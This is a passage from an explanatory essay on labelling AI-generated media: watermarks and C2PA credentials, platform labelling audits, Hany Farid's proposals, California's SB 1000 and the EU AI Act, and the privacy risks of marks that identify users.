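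They are cautious with the public because a correct reading can still mislead. Someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change in one corner of a genuine photograph. The tool would add its watermark and an accurate credential, and a checker that read only the watermark might then label the whole photograph as AI. The study recommends showing people where the edit is and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. According to the study, the most capable attackers, such as governments, will probably be able to defeat all three layers.

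Farid told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that Microsoft's plan "takes a nice big chunk out of" the problem. This judgement fits his front-door comparison, and it is reasonable if most people who spread fakes use popular generators and don't remove the marks. Microsoft's study doesn't measure how many do. Microsoft also has a stake in the answer, since it co-founded C2PA and all 20 of the study's high-confidence results depend on a C2PA hash.

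### When the credential and the watermark disagree

The layers can also contradict each other without any attack on the cryptography. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and gave each an invisible watermark identifying it as AI-made. They then signed the images with C2PA credentials that listed only an edit in a photo program and omitted the optional field for AI origin. Each image then had a valid credential that implied human work and contradicted the watermark.

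The researchers submitted one of these images to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify site, which presented it as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The site checks the credential but not watermarks. It did warn that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. A certificate from a trusted company would have avoided the warning.

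The researchers' solution was a program that compares the two layers and flags a conflict when the credential doesn't mention AI but the watermark shows it was used. The program classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score largely reflects the test conditions, because they used a single, very robust watermark and controlled both the marking and the checking. If editing erased a weaker watermark, only the misleading credential would remain, and the program would find no conflict.

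## Whether companies will label AI content

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would build reliable ways to tell users when content came from AI, such as watermarking. This was one of eight voluntary promises that Scientific American described the following month. Farid's comments in that article are about how well watermarks work, not whether the companies would keep the promise.

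In March, four months before the pledge, Farid wrote in an essay that Route Fifty republished that AI generators should watermark everything they produce. He added that lawmakers could require this if the industry wouldn't do it voluntarily.

In 2024, executives at Meta, LinkedIn and Google also promised to help users recognise AI content on their platforms. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported a test of such promises. Farid told Indicator that the results suggested AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

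### Three steps to a label

Whether a viewer sees a label depends on several companies, as Farid described in his essay for the Content Authenticity Initiative. The generator has to mark the content, platforms such as YouTube and TikTok have to respect the mark, and the browser has to display a label. On a phone, the platform's own app displays it instead.

If each of the three steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 51% of AI content would reach viewers with a label. Perfect marking by the generators would raise that to 64%. If the platform showed no labels, the figure would be zero however good the marks were.

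In early 2026 Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from Meta AI, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. It instead used a metadata field from a standard for news photographs. IPTC, the press industry body that maintains that standard, reports in *AI disclosure on social media* that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

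The chain can also work. In the same test LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models.

### Two audits of the platforms

For its 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, a failure that another company's format can't explain. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

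Every test post contained AI content, so the audit measured how often platforms failed to label AI content, but not how often they wrongly label real photographs. It also doesn't show what share of all AI content carries a label, because that depends on which tools people use.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of Indicator's posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended on how Indicator made the content, which device it uploaded from and which platform it used.

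These were fairly easy cases, because all three companies whose tools Indicator used in March had signed the 2023 pledge, and the five platforms had promised to label synthetic content.

### Do labels cost engagement?

Farid has suggested a motive for the platforms' failures. He told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that if the people who run a platform think an AI label will reduce engagement, they have an incentive not to add one. Platforms earn their advertising money from engagement, which means views, clicks and comments.

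The audits fit this explanation but don't establish it, since neither measured engagement. A company with other priorities would produce the same results. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. That is stronger evidence than a failure to read the data, because the platform has the information and doesn't show it to users. Parsons expected more platforms to start displaying the data.

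LinkedIn and Pinterest also depend on engagement, yet they labelled two-thirds of the posts in the second audit. Platforms have also begun to suppress some AI content. The trade site Compare the Cloud reports in *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* that in January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion lifetime views under its policy on inauthentic content. In August Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed.

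So platforms will sometimes give up views. But they could remove the worst material and still worry that a label would put people off a popular post. An experiment that showed the same posts with and without labels could measure how much a label reduces engagement. Until someone publishes one from inside a large platform, Farid's claim about motive remains a reasonable guess. The audits support his milder remark about priorities much better.

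### Farid's remedies

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the second audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". If Harris is right, the condition Farid set in 2023 for regulation has been met.

His essay also proposed a ban on unmarked generators, which would rely on the Apple and Google app stores, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and GitHub. He wrote that with their help the harm would be "significantly reduced". A small developer may be able to ignore a foreign law but would find it hard to reach the public without any of these companies. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft make AI generators themselves, so they would be policing their own products and their competitors'.

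In *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media* (2025), a PNAS Nexus article, Farid called for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that leave room for creative uses of AI. These interventions include a legal requirement for metadata and watermarks, and systems that link users to what they create. The second idea resembles his 2023 suggestion of putting a user ID in the watermark.

These measures do little about someone who already has an open model, which can run on a home computer without an account that could identify its user. App stores have even less power over a government, which can build its own generator. EFF, the digital rights group, doubts that a government spreading disinformation would be "so polite as to watermark its output".

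Farid's remedies would mostly affect people who use popular services and don't try to hide that they use them. The remedies would miss others, including those with the most money and the strongest reasons to deceive.

### What California and the EU now require

Core transparency duties in both California's AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026). California then rewrote part of its act, and the new version, SB 1000, has been in force since 30 September.

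SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, applies to anyone who makes an AI generator that the public can use in California. The earlier version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Where technically feasible, the maker must put a hidden mark in every image, video and audio file that the system creates or substantially alters. The mark must record the company, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or only altered the content. The maker must also provide a free tool for checking the mark.

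The act requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The watermarks that researchers have attacked cannot reliably meet that standard, so the words "technically feasible" will matter a great deal in any dispute.

Other duties start later, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Together they come close to what Farid asked for:

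| What Farid proposed | California's act |
|---|---|
| Generators mark all their content | In force for images, video and audio, but not text |
| Platforms respect the marks, and viewers see a label | Large platforms must detect provenance data and show it from January 2027 |
| App stores, cloud services and GitHub ban tools that don't comply | Sites that offer generators for download may not knowingly offer such tools from January 2027 |
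| Cameras sign recordings | New devices must let users include provenance data, by default, from January 2028 |
| Watermarks include a user ID | Marks need a unique identifier for the content, not the user |

SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that generators offer users a visible label. Until January, therefore, California requires only the first of the three steps, and the act does not require the platforms that did badly in Indicator's audits to show anything.

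The rule for download sites is narrower than Farid's gatekeeper plan. It covers sites, such as GitHub, that offer a generator's source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It doesn't obviously cover an app store offering an app that sends prompts to a remote server, or a cloud service that rents out computers.

The act reaches some modified open models through their licences. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. But it doesn't have to look for such cases, and it can't send a notice to someone anonymous.

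The fine is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a year of violations would cost about $1.8 million, a very small amount for Google or Meta. State and local authorities can sue, but private individuals can't.

Companies were slow to comply at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published ten days after the duties began, examined 13 companies above California's original threshold. Seven appeared to have no public detector of their own. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. Google has since opened its SynthID Detector to everyone.

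On 30 September, Governor Newsom also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The ban addresses a weakness in Farid's chain that better marking can't fix, although it will deter companies more than anonymous forgers.

The EU AI Act requires providers to make certain AI-generated or manipulated content detectable by machines. According to Indicator, every provider offering its products in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A voluntary code accompanies the act, and the 82 signatories of the code's marking section also agreed to build a detector. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted this section, who called the European rules "aligned" with California's.

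On text, the EU is closer to Farid's wish that generators mark everything. Earp (2026) reports in *Watermarks are not the solution* that Anthropic introduced its text watermark in response to the EU act and says it will use the watermark wherever it offers supported Claude models. A rule in one jurisdiction can therefore change what a company does worldwide.

### Identifying the person behind a file

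Farid's 2023 essay mentions the user ID in a single clause and doesn't discuss who could read it. In *Watermarking & generative AI*, the digital rights group Access Now warns that marks identifying users could help authorities find dissidents or expose whistleblowers. It considers marks that identify only the AI model less dangerous but not harmless. For example, a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to make her writing clearer might face discrimination if the result is labeled as the machine's work.

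Access Now wants people to choose whether their output carries a mark. That would protect the dyslexic writer, but it would defeat Farid's purpose, because anyone planning to deceive would leave it off.

People who never use AI can also have their identities exposed. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) retells an imagined case from a WITNESS report. A documentary film-maker gives her name when she installs editing software, which by default adds her account details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains her name. Nobody set out to identify her, and she had never opened the menu containing the setting that would have prevented it.

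WITNESS generally supports transparency rules but warns in its report that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. The C2PA standard would need no change to allow this.

California's act addresses some of these concerns. The free checking tool may reveal personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that nobody can recall copies already in circulation. A company also can't make people provide more personal information to use its generator than is strictly necessary for compliance. These limits leave little legal support for Farid's idea of linking users to what they make.

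It doesn't rule out tracing, however. Each file has a unique identifier, and the rules for the tool don't stop a company from keeping its own record of which account produced it. Someone deciding whether to believe a picture only needs to know that AI made it, but an investigator tracking a fraudster needs the account and could ask a court to order the company to disclose it. Farid's proposal would be easier to defend if he limited it to that use. Even then, that limit would give little protection to a dissident in a country where the courts do what the government wants.

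### Trusting what has no label

In a TIME opinion article, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) raises a different worry, that watermarks and detectors could give people false confidence in content marked as genuine. The Nikon camera that signed an AI image of a flying pug shows how such a false mark can arise.

Users can make a similar mistake by taking a missing label as a sign that content is authentic. Suppose half the posts in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a third of those and none of the real ones. Of the unlabelled posts, 40% would still be AI-generated. If the platform labelled two-thirds of the AI posts, the level LinkedIn and Pinterest reached in March, the figure would be 25%.

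Better labelling lowers that percentage, so unlabelled content would deserve more trust on average. But a larger share of the remaining fakes would be deliberate, because the platform would detect a casual user's cartoon and miss the work of a forger who removed the mark or used a generator that never added one.

Farid has said he thinks most people want to know the truth, which answers the objection that labels are pointless because viewers will believe what they like. But labels could still create false confidence, because people who want the truth are the most likely to look for a label and draw a conclusion when they find none. Access Now advises treating a missing watermark as a reason to look more closely at the source.
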